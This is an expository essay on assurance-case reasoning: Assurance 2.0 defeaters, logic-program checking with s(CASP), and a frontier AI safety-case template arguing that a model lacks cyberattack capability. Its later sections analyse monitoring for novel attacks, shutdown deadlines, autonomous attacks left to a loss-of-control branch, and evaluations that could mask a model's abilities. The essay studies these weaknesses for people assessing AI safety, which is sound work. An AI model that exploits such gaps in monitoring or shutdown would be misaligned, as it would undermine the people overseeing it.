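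They suggest following up a middling result with a measure that I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing during their wartime codebreaking. To calculate it, divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then take the logarithm. The ratio equals the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence divided by the odds before. In the alarm example, the odds rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6, and the logarithm is 0.78. If the report had raised the probability to 0.99 instead, Good's measure would have been 1.82, while the Keynes measure would have risen only from 0.18 to 0.22.

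An example by Rushby shows why the final probability can mislead. He modelled the testing of a program with made-up figures, which imply that the program is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing and 99.5% likely if it passes. But an incorrect program would also pass 33% of the time, and the evidence scores about 0.5 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, which runs from −1 to 1. When Rushby added a requirement that reviewers first confirm that the specification is testable, incorrect programs passed only 13% of the time and the score rose to 0.76. He recommends such models for exploring which evidence matters and does not expect anyone to take the numbers literally.

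Evidential weight also does not always carry over from a premise to what follows from it. Suppose someone draws a playing card and reports that it is an ace. This raises the probability of "it is the ace of hearts" from 1/52 to 1/4, a Keynes measure of 1.11. That claim entails "the card is red", but the report leaves the probability of a red card at 1/2 and so gives the second claim no support. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require indefeasible support for every part of a combined claim, here both "ace" and "hearts". A high measure of weight is also not enough to accept a claim, since the card is still unlikely to be the ace of hearts.

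Rushby distinguishes "graduated" defeat, which arises because evidence such as testing is always partial, from "noetic" defeat, in which the whole basis of the evidence is flawed. Running more tests of the same kind reduces graduated defeat, but it does not fix noetic defeat, such as when the engineers tested a different version of the software from the one in the pump.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

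When someone attaches a defeater to a claim in Clarissa/asce, the software marks that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. If the authors refute the defeater with another argument, the claims regain their support. If the defeater is right, the authors have to change the argument or the pump, or accept the problem as a residual doubt.

Even a correct defeater usually makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because it may only call the claim into question. Likewise, a false subclaim does not imply that the claim above it is false. Inferring that would be the formal fallacy of denying the antecedent.

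Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, which combines how likely a doubt is to matter with how bad the result would be. A "significant" doubt is above the threshold for concern and must be removed or reduced. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. In their example, static analysis, which uses software to examine a program without running it, leaves some questions for people to settle. Ten such questions may be acceptable, but a hundred may be too many. A group of minor doubts is "manageable" if its total risk stays below the threshold, and doubts are "negligible" if even a large number of them would not matter. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the end.

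Reviewers then ignore these doubts when judging whether the case is sound. A "sound" case may therefore contain known problems, and the verdict is only as reliable as the estimates of their risk.

### How this differs from classical logic

Most of the work in an assurance case goes into deciding which statements may serve as premises, whereas in a logic textbook the premises are given and the reader only has to determine what follows from them. Rushby accepts that the need to judge the premises makes the whole argument inductive, even if every interior step is deductive.

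Reviewers of a case also have to agree on what its claims mean in their setting, whereas a classically valid form stays valid whatever its terms stand for. Rushby imagines a reviewer who challenges "all men are mortal" by pointing to a CD about "the immortal James Brown". The author can answer that Brown is dead, or define "mortal" as "lives no more than 200 years" and cite records of human lifespans. The new definition changes what the argument proves. Some claims are relevant only if others are true. "The software passed its tests" supports a claim about the pump only if the pump contains that software. Rushby lets reviewers read each claim on the assumption that the claims before it are true, and the fixed order prevents circular reasoning.

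How much evidence reviewers need to accept a premise depends on the stakes. DO-178C, a guideline for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 69 and 62 for the next two levels, and 26 for the fourth. Rushby interprets some of this reduction as lowering the threshold for evidence. He accepts a lower threshold but objects to dropping a subclaim, because the step above it would no longer be deductive. He concedes that one could describe weaker evidence for a claim as strong evidence for a weaker claim, and calls his preference for the first description "pragmatic". Under that description, two cases can both be called "sound" with different amounts of evidence, so readers need to know what threshold the reviewers used.

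Even for aircraft, reviewers do not need near-certainty from the argument alone. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and f the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight. Rushby gives the probability of n flights without a failure as

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

If p is 0.9, the result is at least 0.9 for any number of flights, because software without faults does not fail. But if regulators approved ten types of aircraft on this basis, they should expect one to have faulty software. So they also need a record of flights without failures, which begins with test flights and grows while the aircraft are in service.

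The remaining difference concerns new information. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but an assurance case has to allow new information to do so. Suppose the infusion pump's case contains the repaired hazard argument, with "hazard identification found every hazard" as the side-claim and "all identified hazards are managed" as the other premise. The reviewers accept both premises and approve the pump. A nurse then reports an electric shock, and the engineers confirm that the pump has no control against shocks.

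If someone adds "the shock hazard is not managed" to the premises, the conclusion that all hazards are managed still follows in classical logic. So does any other conclusion, including the opposite one, because the premises now contradict each other. At least one premise must be false, but logic alone can't determine which. The engineers can tell because shock is missing from the hazard log.

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would attach the defeater "the team missed electric shock" to the side-claim. This leaves the side-claim and every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim, although the step itself is still valid. Adding shock to the log and insulating the pump deal with this hazard but do not restore the side-claim, because a search that missed one hazard may have missed others. Restoring it requires new evidence, such as an explanation of why the team overlooked shock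 and the results of a second search by other people.

### Does deduction only move the uncertainty?

Graydon objected that Rushby's deductivism only moves the uncertainty into the premises. If premises p₁ to pₙ do not entail a conclusion c, an author can always add the premise "if p₁ to pₙ, then c", and c follows by modus ponens. For example, "Pigs can fly; if pigs can fly, the pump is safe; therefore the pump is safe" is valid. A step made valid in this way may be no more convincing than the invalid one it replaced.

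Rushby agrees that his method turns doubts about a step into doubts about evidence, but insists that "this is not a trick". Anyone who writes a deductive step has to name everything it relies on and give evidence for it, so reviewers can see what to challenge, whereas an inductive step can be written without showing how close it comes to being deductive.

Rushby gives the same answer to a problem about scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, but only if nothing rigid encloses it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought such lists of conditions raise a real difficulty for how scientific theories work. Rushby would have the case's author claim that the listed conditions are sufficient and support that claim with evidence, as with a list of hazards.

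How much this achieves depends on which premise the author adds. "If the hazard identification was adequate, it found every hazard" only restates the doubtful step, so a reviewer has nothing new to ask about. "The hazard identification found every hazard" is a claim about the pump that a reviewer can test by comparing the log with incident reports from similar pumps or by asking a second team to search independently.

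But the gap reappears one level down. Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that the team identified all hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. They suggest that evidence of a well-accepted method, carried out diligently, might be enough to establish it. This again infers a complete list of hazards from good work, which is the inference that made the original hazard argument invalid. The inference is now part of a step from evidence to a claim, where Assurance 2.0 permits uncertainty.

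Rushby also argues that nobody can estimate the doubt in an inductive step, because authors who knew anything about the missing premise would have a duty to add it, so they must know nothing about it. But reviewers can sometimes estimate the doubt without knowing what is missing. If 5 of 50 earlier hazard analyses by the same method were later found to have missed a serious hazard, a reviewer could put the doubt about a new analysis at roughly 10%. Rushby himself lists a method's "historical effectiveness" among the grounds for judging whether an analysis is complete. Reviewers can use that record whether the step is written as inductive or deductive.

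Strict premises also have a drawback. Goodenough and colleagues doubt that a hazard analysis will ever find every hazard. If they are right, the deductive argument's premise that the analysis found them all is probably false, whereas the inductive argument starts from true premises and reaches a cautious conclusion. The case's author could narrow both the premise and the top-level claim to "credible" hazards, or could record "a missed hazard" as a residual doubt. Recording the doubt requires estimating its risk, and Rushby says people who write inductive steps cannot make that kind of estimate.

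Rushby's reply is therefore good advice on how to write a case. Following it gives reviewers a definite sentence to dispute and stops authors from drawing a strong conclusion from a weak premise unnoticed. But it does not make the system more likely to be safe, and a developer should get no credit for validity alone. The method is also less strict in practice than its slogan. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for arguments "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and recommend labelling a case "inductive" if it still contains inductive steps, unanswered defeaters or unsupported claims.

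### Rival accounts of good inference

An author who follows Toulmin would leave the hazard step inductive and add "presumably" to its conclusion. That warns readers of the uncertainty, whereas in Assurance 2.0 the claim reads the same whether the evidence barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. But Toulmin's model gives no rule for combining thirty uses of "presumably" into one verdict. Rushby sees a use for inductive reasoning during development, when authors have not yet found all the premises they need, and expects the steps to become deductive only at the end.

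Researchers in defeasible reasoning study what people should conclude when their information is incomplete or contradictory. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to an emergency physician revising a diagnosis as test results arrive. In a well-known system by Dung, an argument is "in" if every argument that attacks it is "out", and "out" if at least one of its attackers is "in". The argument that the pump's hazards are all managed starts "in". The nurse's report attacks it and puts it "out". If an investigator then shows that the shock came from a different device, the report is "out" and the original argument is "in" again.

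Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such systems because they want authors to resolve contradictions before anyone relies on the case. That is reasonable when a regulator can delay approval, but less helpful if hospitals are already using the pump and someone has to decide before the investigation is over whether to withdraw it.

Eliminative argumentation goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. An author who uses it tries to refute "the system is unsafe" instead of proving "the system is safe", though the two are equivalent in classical logic. Engineers have used the approach on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage. A major advantage is that authors have to start from what might be wrong, which counteracts the tendency to look only for confirmation.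 But refuting every listed reason establishes safety only if the list is complete, so the approach has the same gap as the hazard argument. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that authors could inflate the number of refuted defeaters by listing trivial variations. They prefer positive arguments but let authors include eliminative ones. They admit that any argument from a list of hazards shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

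*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes five kinds of reasoning, each with examples, and rejects the idea that one kind is enough. The last column of this table, which is not part of the framework, applies Rushby's test by listing a premise that would make each step deductive.

| Reasoning | Example | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | A document evaluation system meets its criteria for policy, testing, control and monitoring, so it is safe | Any such system that meets all four sets of criteria is safe |
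| Inductive | A new language model does as well as widely used ones on safety benchmarks, so it is safe | The widely used models are safe, and any model that matches them on these benchmarks is too |
| Abductive (inferring the best explanation) | A system kept crashing; engineers fixed a memory leak and the crashes stopped, so the leak was the cause | Nothing else could have stopped the crashes |
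| Statistical | The estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25, so the system is acceptable | The estimate is less than 0.07 too low, and any system below the limit is acceptable |
| Analogical | A diagnostic tool differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years, so it is safe | The older tool is safe, and the new interface cannot make it unsafe |

Every example can be made deductive by adding premises, so the framework does not refute Rushby. Even the example labelled "deductive" needs one. But the missing premises need different checks. For the analogy, a reviewer should ask how doctors might misread the new interface, and for the crashes, what else the engineers changed that day. The five labels help reviewers find such questions.

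The framework's case for several kinds of reasoning is that developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may change the model without telling the companies that use it. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, consider near-complete understanding of how a system works essential to justified confidence, and they leave AI systems to other papers. Nobody understands a large language model that well. An author can still write deductive steps about one, but most of the premises will rest on tests and comparisons, so the difficult judgements will all be about evidence.

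*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls for a "pass condition" for each kind of reasoning, so that reviewers can check whether an author has used it properly. Much depends on how that condition is worded. In the paper's statistical example, the system passes because 0.18 is less than 0.25, with no allowance for error in the estimate.

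## Checking an assurance case with a logic program

Assurance 2.0's software, Clarissa/asce, checks validity using only the shape of a diagram, without analysing the words in the boxes. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that also checks some of the wording. It translates a case into a logic program, a set of facts and if–then rules from which a solver derives conclusions. The US military research agency DARPA funded the work, and the team included Bloomfield and Rushby.

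### From sentences to rules

An author starts by marking the object, property and environment in each claim and item of evidence. The paper's main example is ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones. In the claim "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment", the object is `arducopter_software`, the property is `fit_for_purpose` and the environment is `arducopterEnv`. If a claim has several objects and properties, the author also has to record which properties apply to which objects. For example, "consistent" may apply to both the high-level and low-level requirements, but "traceable to test cases" only to the low-level ones.

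The software then exports the case. Evidence becomes facts, arguments become rules, and the top-level claim becomes a query, which is a question for the solver. This is the rule for the top of the ArduCopter case, with shortened names:

```
holds(c29) :- holds(c30), holds(s30),
    claim(arducopter_software, fit_for_purpose, arducopterEnv).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". C29 is the claim that the software is fit for purpose. C30 is the claim that it has three general properties, described below, and S30 is a side-claim about using those properties to show compliance.

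The last condition is the content of C29 itself. Unless the author has specified how the objects and properties relate, the software adds this content to the program as a fact, so the condition is always met. The rule then succeeds whenever C30 and S30 hold, regardless of C29's content.

The invalid hazard argument for the infusion pump would therefore pass the check. Its main step would become the rule "all hazards are managed if the identification was adequate and all identified hazards are managed". Given both premises, the solver would derive the conclusion, because the translation turns the doubtful inference itself into a premise. The argument would pass even if its first premise were irrelevant, such as "the pump is blue".

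An earlier paper from the same project, *CLARISSA* (2023), lists "sub-claims deductively entail claims" among its structural checks, but the structure of a diagram cannot establish that. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the software treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it.

### How the solver answers a query

The solver, s(CASP), is a system for answer set programming. In this kind of programming, people describe what a solution must satisfy and leave the search to a solver, as Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner explain in their 2009 primer, *Answer Set Programming*. In their first example, a programmer writes down the rules of Sudoku but no method for solving the puzzle. An answer set is a set of statements that a program's facts and rules jointly support.

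s(CASP) is goal-directed, so it works backwards from the query, whereas many answer set solvers compute whole answer sets. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the query, then tries to derive each of that rule's conditions in the same way until it reaches facts. If it succeeds, the user gets a tree of the facts and rules that led to the claim. If it fails, the user can run the negated query to get a tree that shows which condition was missing.

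### Negation as failure

Logic programs often treat a statement as false if the solver cannot derive it. This is negation as failure, written "not". Here is an invented program about the infusion pump:

```
all_managed   :- log_complete, log_managed.
log_complete  :- search_done, not missed_hazard.
missed_hazard :- shock_reported.
```

Suppose the program also contains the facts `search_done` and `log_managed`, and the query is `all_managed`. The query depends on `log_complete`, which requires `not missed_hazard`. The solver therefore tries to derive `missed_hazard`, but the only rule for `missed_hazard` requires `shock_reported`, which is not among the facts. The attempt fails, so `not missed_hazard` succeeds, and the solver concludes that all hazards are managed.

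Now a nurse reports a shock, and someone adds the fact `shock_reported`. The solver can derive `missed_hazard`, so it can no longer derive `log_complete` or `all_managed`. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when adding a fact can remove an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic.

Classical negation, written "-", requires a reason to think the statement is false. If the second rule contained `-missed_hazard`, the solver would need a fact or rule establishing that the team had missed nothing. The program has none, so the solver could not derive `all_managed` even before the nurse's report.

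Schlipf writes in *Formalizing a logic for logic programming* that negation as failure "clearly is not logically sound", but that people use it constantly in everyday reasoning. A traveller who sees no 3 a.m. train in the timetable can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, because timetables list all the trains. Without a complete list, the same inference is the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added classical negation to logic programs so that they could deal with incomplete information.

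For defeaters, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues use classical negation in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (2024). In simplified form, their rule for a claim that rests directly on evidence is:

```
claim :- evidence_present, -defeater.
```

If someone has recorded a defeater but nobody has investigated it, the solver can derive neither the defeater nor its negation, so the claim stays unsupported, which is the cautious choice. But if nobody has recorded a defeater, the rule doesn't require one to be ruled out, and the evidence is enough to support the claim. A team that never thinks of electric shock therefore gets the same reassuring answer as in the pump program.

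The group simulated a software update to show how a claim is withdrawn. The new code depended on log4j, a software library with a known vulnerability. An analysis tool automatically ran again and reported that the code now violated a security property. Another program then generated a defeater and attached it to the claim that relied on that property.

Some programs have several answer sets. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) gives the example of two rules, "a if not b" and "b if not a", which produce one answer set containing only a and another containing only b. s(CASP) reports success if the query holds in at least one answer set, so a successful query for a does not show that a holds in all of them. The pump program avoids this problem because it has only one answer set. The problem could arise with a technique that Murugesan and colleagues are exploring, which uses loops like the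 one in that example to find defeaters automatically. If the solver may assume that a defeater is true or false, a successful query may mean only that the claim holds when the defeater is false.

### The six checks

Murugesan and colleagues use the solver for six checks. Two involve "theories", which in Assurance 2.0 are reusable pieces of argument with blanks to fill in for each system.

| Check | What the solver looks for | Example |
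|---|---|---|
| Indefeasible justification | A derivation of the top-level claim with no unresolved defeaters | An active defeater against one subclaim blocks the derivation |
| Correct use of theories | Properties that match the theory, and objects of the right type in its blanks | A theory about code analysis needs a tool, some code and a property |
| Consistency | Combinations of properties that experts have forbidden | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
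| Adequacy | Combinations of properties that experts have required | Claims about test conformance need evidence that the tests passed and covered the requirements and the code |
| Completeness | A required property for every object of a type | Every assessment is finished |
| Compatibility of theories | Theories that experts have declared incompatible | One theory assumes the strictest level of aircraft software assurance, another a lower level |

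The first check also includes a search for unresolved defeaters, which *CLARISSA* lists among the things Clarissa/asce can report without the solver.

The consistency and adequacy checks depend on rules that experts write for each field. An earlier paper by Murugesan and colleagues, *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (2023), shows why with a case meant to persuade a father that a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. If one box attributes good driving habits to Tim and another attributes bad ones, the solver finds no conflict, because it treats these as two unrelated symbols. Someone has to add the rule that bad driving habits are the negation of good ones.

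A rule could also expose the gap in the pump's hazard argument. An expert might require any claim about all hazards to rest on a claim with the property `found_every_hazard`. A case with only `identification_adequate` would then fail the adequacy check. Once the expert had spotted the problem, the software could look for it in every later case and new version. This makes the tool more useful for automating a checklist than for judging whether an argument is valid.

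### The ArduCopter case

The ArduCopter case is an argument that the software is fit to fly surveillance missions by itself within a set boundary. It has three main branches, one for each of the general properties in C30: the requirements capture what the software should do, the software meets them, and the software has no unacceptable effects. The authors used four theories to build the argument. The evidence includes tests, reviews and formal verification.

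Murugesan and colleagues describe the case as realistic in size but do not say how many boxes it has. Two of its claims are numbered C102 and C107, which suggests around a hundred or more. They also do not report running times or the total number of faults found.

They do describe one specific finding. Their completeness rule required every assessment of ArduCopter to have the property `process_complete`, and the solver searched for an exception:

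```
assessment(X), not process_complete(X)
```

It found `security_assessment`. Negation as failure is cautious here because a missing statement produces a warning. In the pump program, a missing statement produced reassurance. The warning does not show that the security assessment is unfinished, since the author may have forgotten to mark it as complete.

The paper also shows the output for software that is not innocuous, but only to explain the adequacy check. The authors themselves recorded defeaters throughout the case. According to *CLARISSA*, most of these were objections that a justification was inadequate or that a claim needed more evidence. Such objections concern whether the premises support the conclusion, which the solver does not check.

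The completeness check also covers only the objects the author has declared. If nobody declares a privacy assessment, the solver cannot report that it is unfinished. The 2023 version instead required the case to use every declared combination of object, property and environment at least once. Murugesan and colleagues note that an author can resolve a warning by adding evidence or by removing the unused item from the declared list. A reviewer should therefore ask what the author has removed and why.

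### What people still have to judge

People have to decide whether the marked-up terms mean the same as the original sentence. Suppose an author marks "The monitor detects most attempts to steal the model" with the object `monitor` and the property `detects_theft`. The markup drops the word "most", so a later rule may treat the property as covering every attempt. *LLM-AR* (2025), a paper on using logical rules to predict whether company founders will succeed, points out that first-order logic cannot express words such as "most" and "usually". A reviewer who reads only the solver's output would not see that the original sentence made a weaker claim.

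Marking up every box by hand is tedious, so the team added language models that suggest the terms. Bloomfield (2024) reports in *Assuring Transformative Technologies* that automatic formalisation was about 96% accurate on anonymised claims from real cases. At that rate, a case with a hundred claims would have about four errors. A typical cause is a claim too general to interpret without more context. An error in one important claim can change the meaning of the whole case, so someone still has to compare each sentence with its formal version.

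People also have to decide whether the evidence is true and supports the claim. In the rule quoted above, `evidence_present` means only that the evidence exists. Reviewers can tell the program whether they think the evidence strongly supports the claim, but the solver does not read the documents. In an example from Murugesan and colleagues, a testimonial praises Tim's driving but mentions a minor accident, while another box claims he has had none. The solver can find this contradiction only if someone marks the accident as a property of Tim. An author who missed the remark when writing the case would probably miss it again when marking it up.

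### Evaluation and later work

In 2023, Murugesan and colleagues called their preliminary results on complex systems promising. A year later, they reported "positive feedback from assurance authors and evaluators" on case studies from avionics and the nuclear industry, and referred readers to a forthcoming DARPA report for details. Neither paper compares reviewers who use the solver with reviewers who don't, or measures how many planted errors the solver finds. The positive feedback may show that people like the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool helps them reject bad arguments.

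It is also unclear how much of the nuclear work involved the solver. Bloomfield describes a case study of HARDENS, a demonstration reactor protection system, and says the study left out some parts of the method, including the export to Prolog. If this is the nuclear case study that Murugesan and colleagues mean, the feedback on it was about other parts of Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield also describes a follow-on project that uses an approach based on Assurance 2.0 and is intended to make the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of digital safety systems more efficient.

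More recent papers combine logic with language models in other ways. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) puts formal review rules for GSN cases into a language model's prompt instead of running them in a solver. *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models* (2026) uses logical rules to guide a model as it extracts facts from text. This might help with marking up claims, though the paper is not about assurance cases.

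*LOGicalThought* (2025), which is also about other kinds of text, uses a language model to write the whole logic program, including rules with exceptions. The program may contain errors, so software corrects its syntax before a solver runs it. Syntax correction can add a missing full stop at the end of a rule, but it can't fix a rule that uses "adequate" where the argument requires "complete".

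## A cyber misuse argument checked step by step

An AI developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a certain harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for an inability argument of this kind about cyberattacks, which developers could fill in for their own models. The researchers, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, and because developers were already relying on it, sometimes without spelling it out.

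Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expanded one part of the template with invented details and checked it against the rules of Assurance 2.0. They wrote the expanded argument to see what the method would reveal about it, and they do not claim that the argument is strong.

### The template

The template uses CAE. Its claim about cyber risk is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and a decomposition step splits this into two sub-claims:

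- The system would not uplift attackers who use conventional cyberattacks, even if it had no safeguards.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The side-claim is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for it because the two categories are opposites, which makes the claim true by logic.

That is correct about attacks, but the sub-claims don't cover all of them. "Uplift" means helping a human attacker, so a conventional attack that the model carries out by itself falls under neither sub-claim. The paper calls threats from AI systems acting autonomously speculative and leaves them to later work. A full safety case would have a separate branch on loss of control, which could deal with such attacks, but then the claim about cyber risk should explicitly exclude them.

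To support the sub-claim about conventional attacks, a developer describes several "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert looks for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer then tests the AI model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The AI model counts as safe if it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

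Goemans and colleagues reason that developers need to test only the "easiest" risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in other areas. This step is inductive. To make it deductive, an author would have to add the premise that any AI model able to help with a harder attack can also help with an easier one. That premise needs evidence, since a model's abilities may be uneven.

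In the other branch, the template relies on the developer's response rather than an inability argument, because nobody can list novel attacks in advance and test for them. The developer has to show that it monitors for new kinds of attack, revises the safety case when it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly. Even perfect evidence of all this would not establish "no risk of novel cyberattacks", because a quick response only limits the damage.

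### The seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues fill in this branch with deadlines. Their argument runs as follows:

- **Detection:** monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- **Revision:** the developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection.
- **Removal:** the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.
- Therefore, detecting a novel type of attack and taking the system offline takes at most seven days.

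The deadlines of one, five and one days add up to seven, but the argument is invalid. Suppose monitoring detects an attack after one day and the developer finishes the updated safety case on day 6. The executives then argue until day 9 before accepting that the system is no longer safe, and engineers switch it off on day 10. If the removal deadline runs from the executives' decision, the developer has met every deadline, but the conclusion is still false.

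Barrett and colleagues therefore add a warrant, as a side-claim, that the three activities run in sequence without delay between them. The derivation first uses conjunction introduction to combine the detection, revision and removal claims with the warrant into a single premise. It then uses modus ponens with the rule "if all four are true, the whole process takes at most seven days" to reach the conclusion.

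Barrett and colleagues describe this slightly differently. They combine only the three sub-claims and apply modus ponens to the result and the warrant. But modus ponens needs an "if … then" premise, and "the activities run in sequence without delay" isn't one. Arithmetic supplies the missing rule. Let d, r, f and o be the times, in days from the start of the attack, at which the developer detects it, finishes the revision, treats the safety claim as false, and takes the system offline:

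d ≤ 1, r ≤ d + 5, f = r, o ≤ f + 1

It follows that o ≤ 7. The warrant contributes only f = r. It does not have to rule out a delay between detection and revision, because the five days for the revision are counted from detection.

Writing out the times also shows that "becoming false" is ambiguous. The claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk becomes false when the risk arises, perhaps before anyone has noticed an attack. The derivation instead needs the moment when the updated safety case shows that the claim is false. Huang's telephone agent had the same gap between a contract ending and a record showing that it had ended.

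The revision claim is only that the update will be on time. If the update wrongly shows that the risk is still acceptable, the developer will leave the system running. So the argument also needs a claim that the update will show the risk to be unacceptable whenever it is.

The argument must also show that an attack would cause only an acceptable amount of harm in the seven days. The evidence in the fragment is that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. The conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. But the historical period starts when somebody detects the attack, while the developer's starts with the attack itself, so the historical figure leaves out losses before detection. An AI-enabled attack might also spread faster than earlier ones, and switching off the model does not remove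 malicious software already running on victims' computers. If the developer has published the model, it cannot switch off other people's copies.

### Doubts about the premises

Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to the monitoring evidence, which is that novel attacks launched without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. They cite Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the phone spyware Pegasus. The detection claim covers every novel attack, so a single missed attack would refute it, and attackers work hard to avoid detection. A good monitoring record does not prove the claim, because the log contains only attacks that somebody found. It could show that the developer caught each of them within a day even if the monitoring had missed half of all attacks.

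The evidence for the removal claim is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. The defeater is that decision-makers under pressure to keep the system online do not follow the protocol. A reviewer can accept that the test succeeded and still doubt that executives would switch off a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. The same pressure also casts doubt on the warrant, because executives would have a reason to delay after reading the updated safety case.

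If the developer cannot remove the doubt about monitoring, Assurance 2.0 allows it to remain as a residual doubt only after someone has assessed its risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that this assessment may be impossible. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks, and for the same reason nobody can say how likely or harmful an undetected attack would be. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other harms from advanced AI, and suggest arguing instead that society or the system could withstand an unforeseen attack.

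Their checklist for reviewers also includes two fallacies that the CAE notation does not prevent. One is equivocation, for example on "uplift", which may have a more demanding meaning near the top of the argument than further down. In the template's risk models, a system "cannot uplift" a non-expert if it cannot raise that person to the next tier. A model could take a non-expert most of the way there, or let an existing attacker hit a thousand targets instead of one, and still pass. Readers would probably assume that the higher claim rules out both. Goemans and colleagues themselves call for a definition of uplift that includes the scale and frequency of attacks.

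The example of circularity is an evaluation designed on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability being tested. Testers might be so sure of this that they record any success on a difficult exercise as a scoring error. The model then gets a failing score whatever it can do, and the developer cites that score as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Combining confidence across a case

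The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions might assign probabilities to claims. Barrett and colleagues tried two methods of combining such probabilities, both from Assurance 2.0.

In the product method, the reviewer multiplies the confidence in all the premises of a step, including the side-claim. In the sum of doubts method, the reviewer subtracts each confidence from 1 to get the doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1. The seven-day fragment has seven components: the evidence for each of the three sub-claims, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and the warrant. Barrett and colleagues made up these values for illustration:

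| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

With a confidence of 0.8 in the warrant, the product method gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 17%. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a negative number, which counts as zero.

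To reach 95% by either method, with the doubt spread evenly, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard for claims about future attacks and executives' decisions, and the fragment is only a small part of a case. With 100 components at 99.3% each, the product is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%, and the sum of doubts guarantees only 1 − 100 × 0.007, or 30%. Reaching 95% would then take about 99.95% confidence in each component. The same problem arises when reviewers use words instead of numbers. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests that combining 15 to 25 "high" ratings might yield "medium".

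These figures estimate the probability that every premise is true, not the probability that the conclusion is true. If detection took two days and revision three, for example, the developer would still meet the seven-day limit.

The product method assumes that the components are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of another. Barrett and colleagues doubt this for their own example, because monitoring, revision and removal may share a team and a budget. The sum of doubts method does not assume independence, although they write that it does. However the premises are related, the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. It equals that sum when no two premises can be false together, which is a different condition from independence. The probability that all 100 components are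 true could therefore be as low as 30%. It could also be as high as 99.3%, if all the doubts have a single common cause, so that the components are either all true or all false.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. They found that both produce very low values at the top of a large case and take little account of how the argument works. They still consider the product right for the seven-day claim, because each sub-claim builds on the success of the one before. Multiplying is correct even if the sub-claims are not independent, provided the reviewer estimates the confidence in removal on the assumption that detection and revision have succeeded.

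Their figure is 21.8% because they multiply only the values for the three sub-claims. Including the warrant lowers it to the 17% above. Writing down the missing premise, as Rushby recommends, therefore lowers the score even though it improves the argument. Earlier versions of the method let assessors compensate by raising the result by hand, which Barrett and colleagues criticise as subjective.

Several pieces of evidence can also support the same claim directly instead of forming a chain. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a reviewer who is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis. If the two methods fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Barrett and colleagues mention two sources that could be combined this way in the seven-day case: discussions on hidden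 websites and threat reports that companies share. If each independently gave 60% confidence in detection, together they would give 84%, and the 17% would rise to about 24%. The calculation would be too optimistic if an attacker knew how to avoid both.

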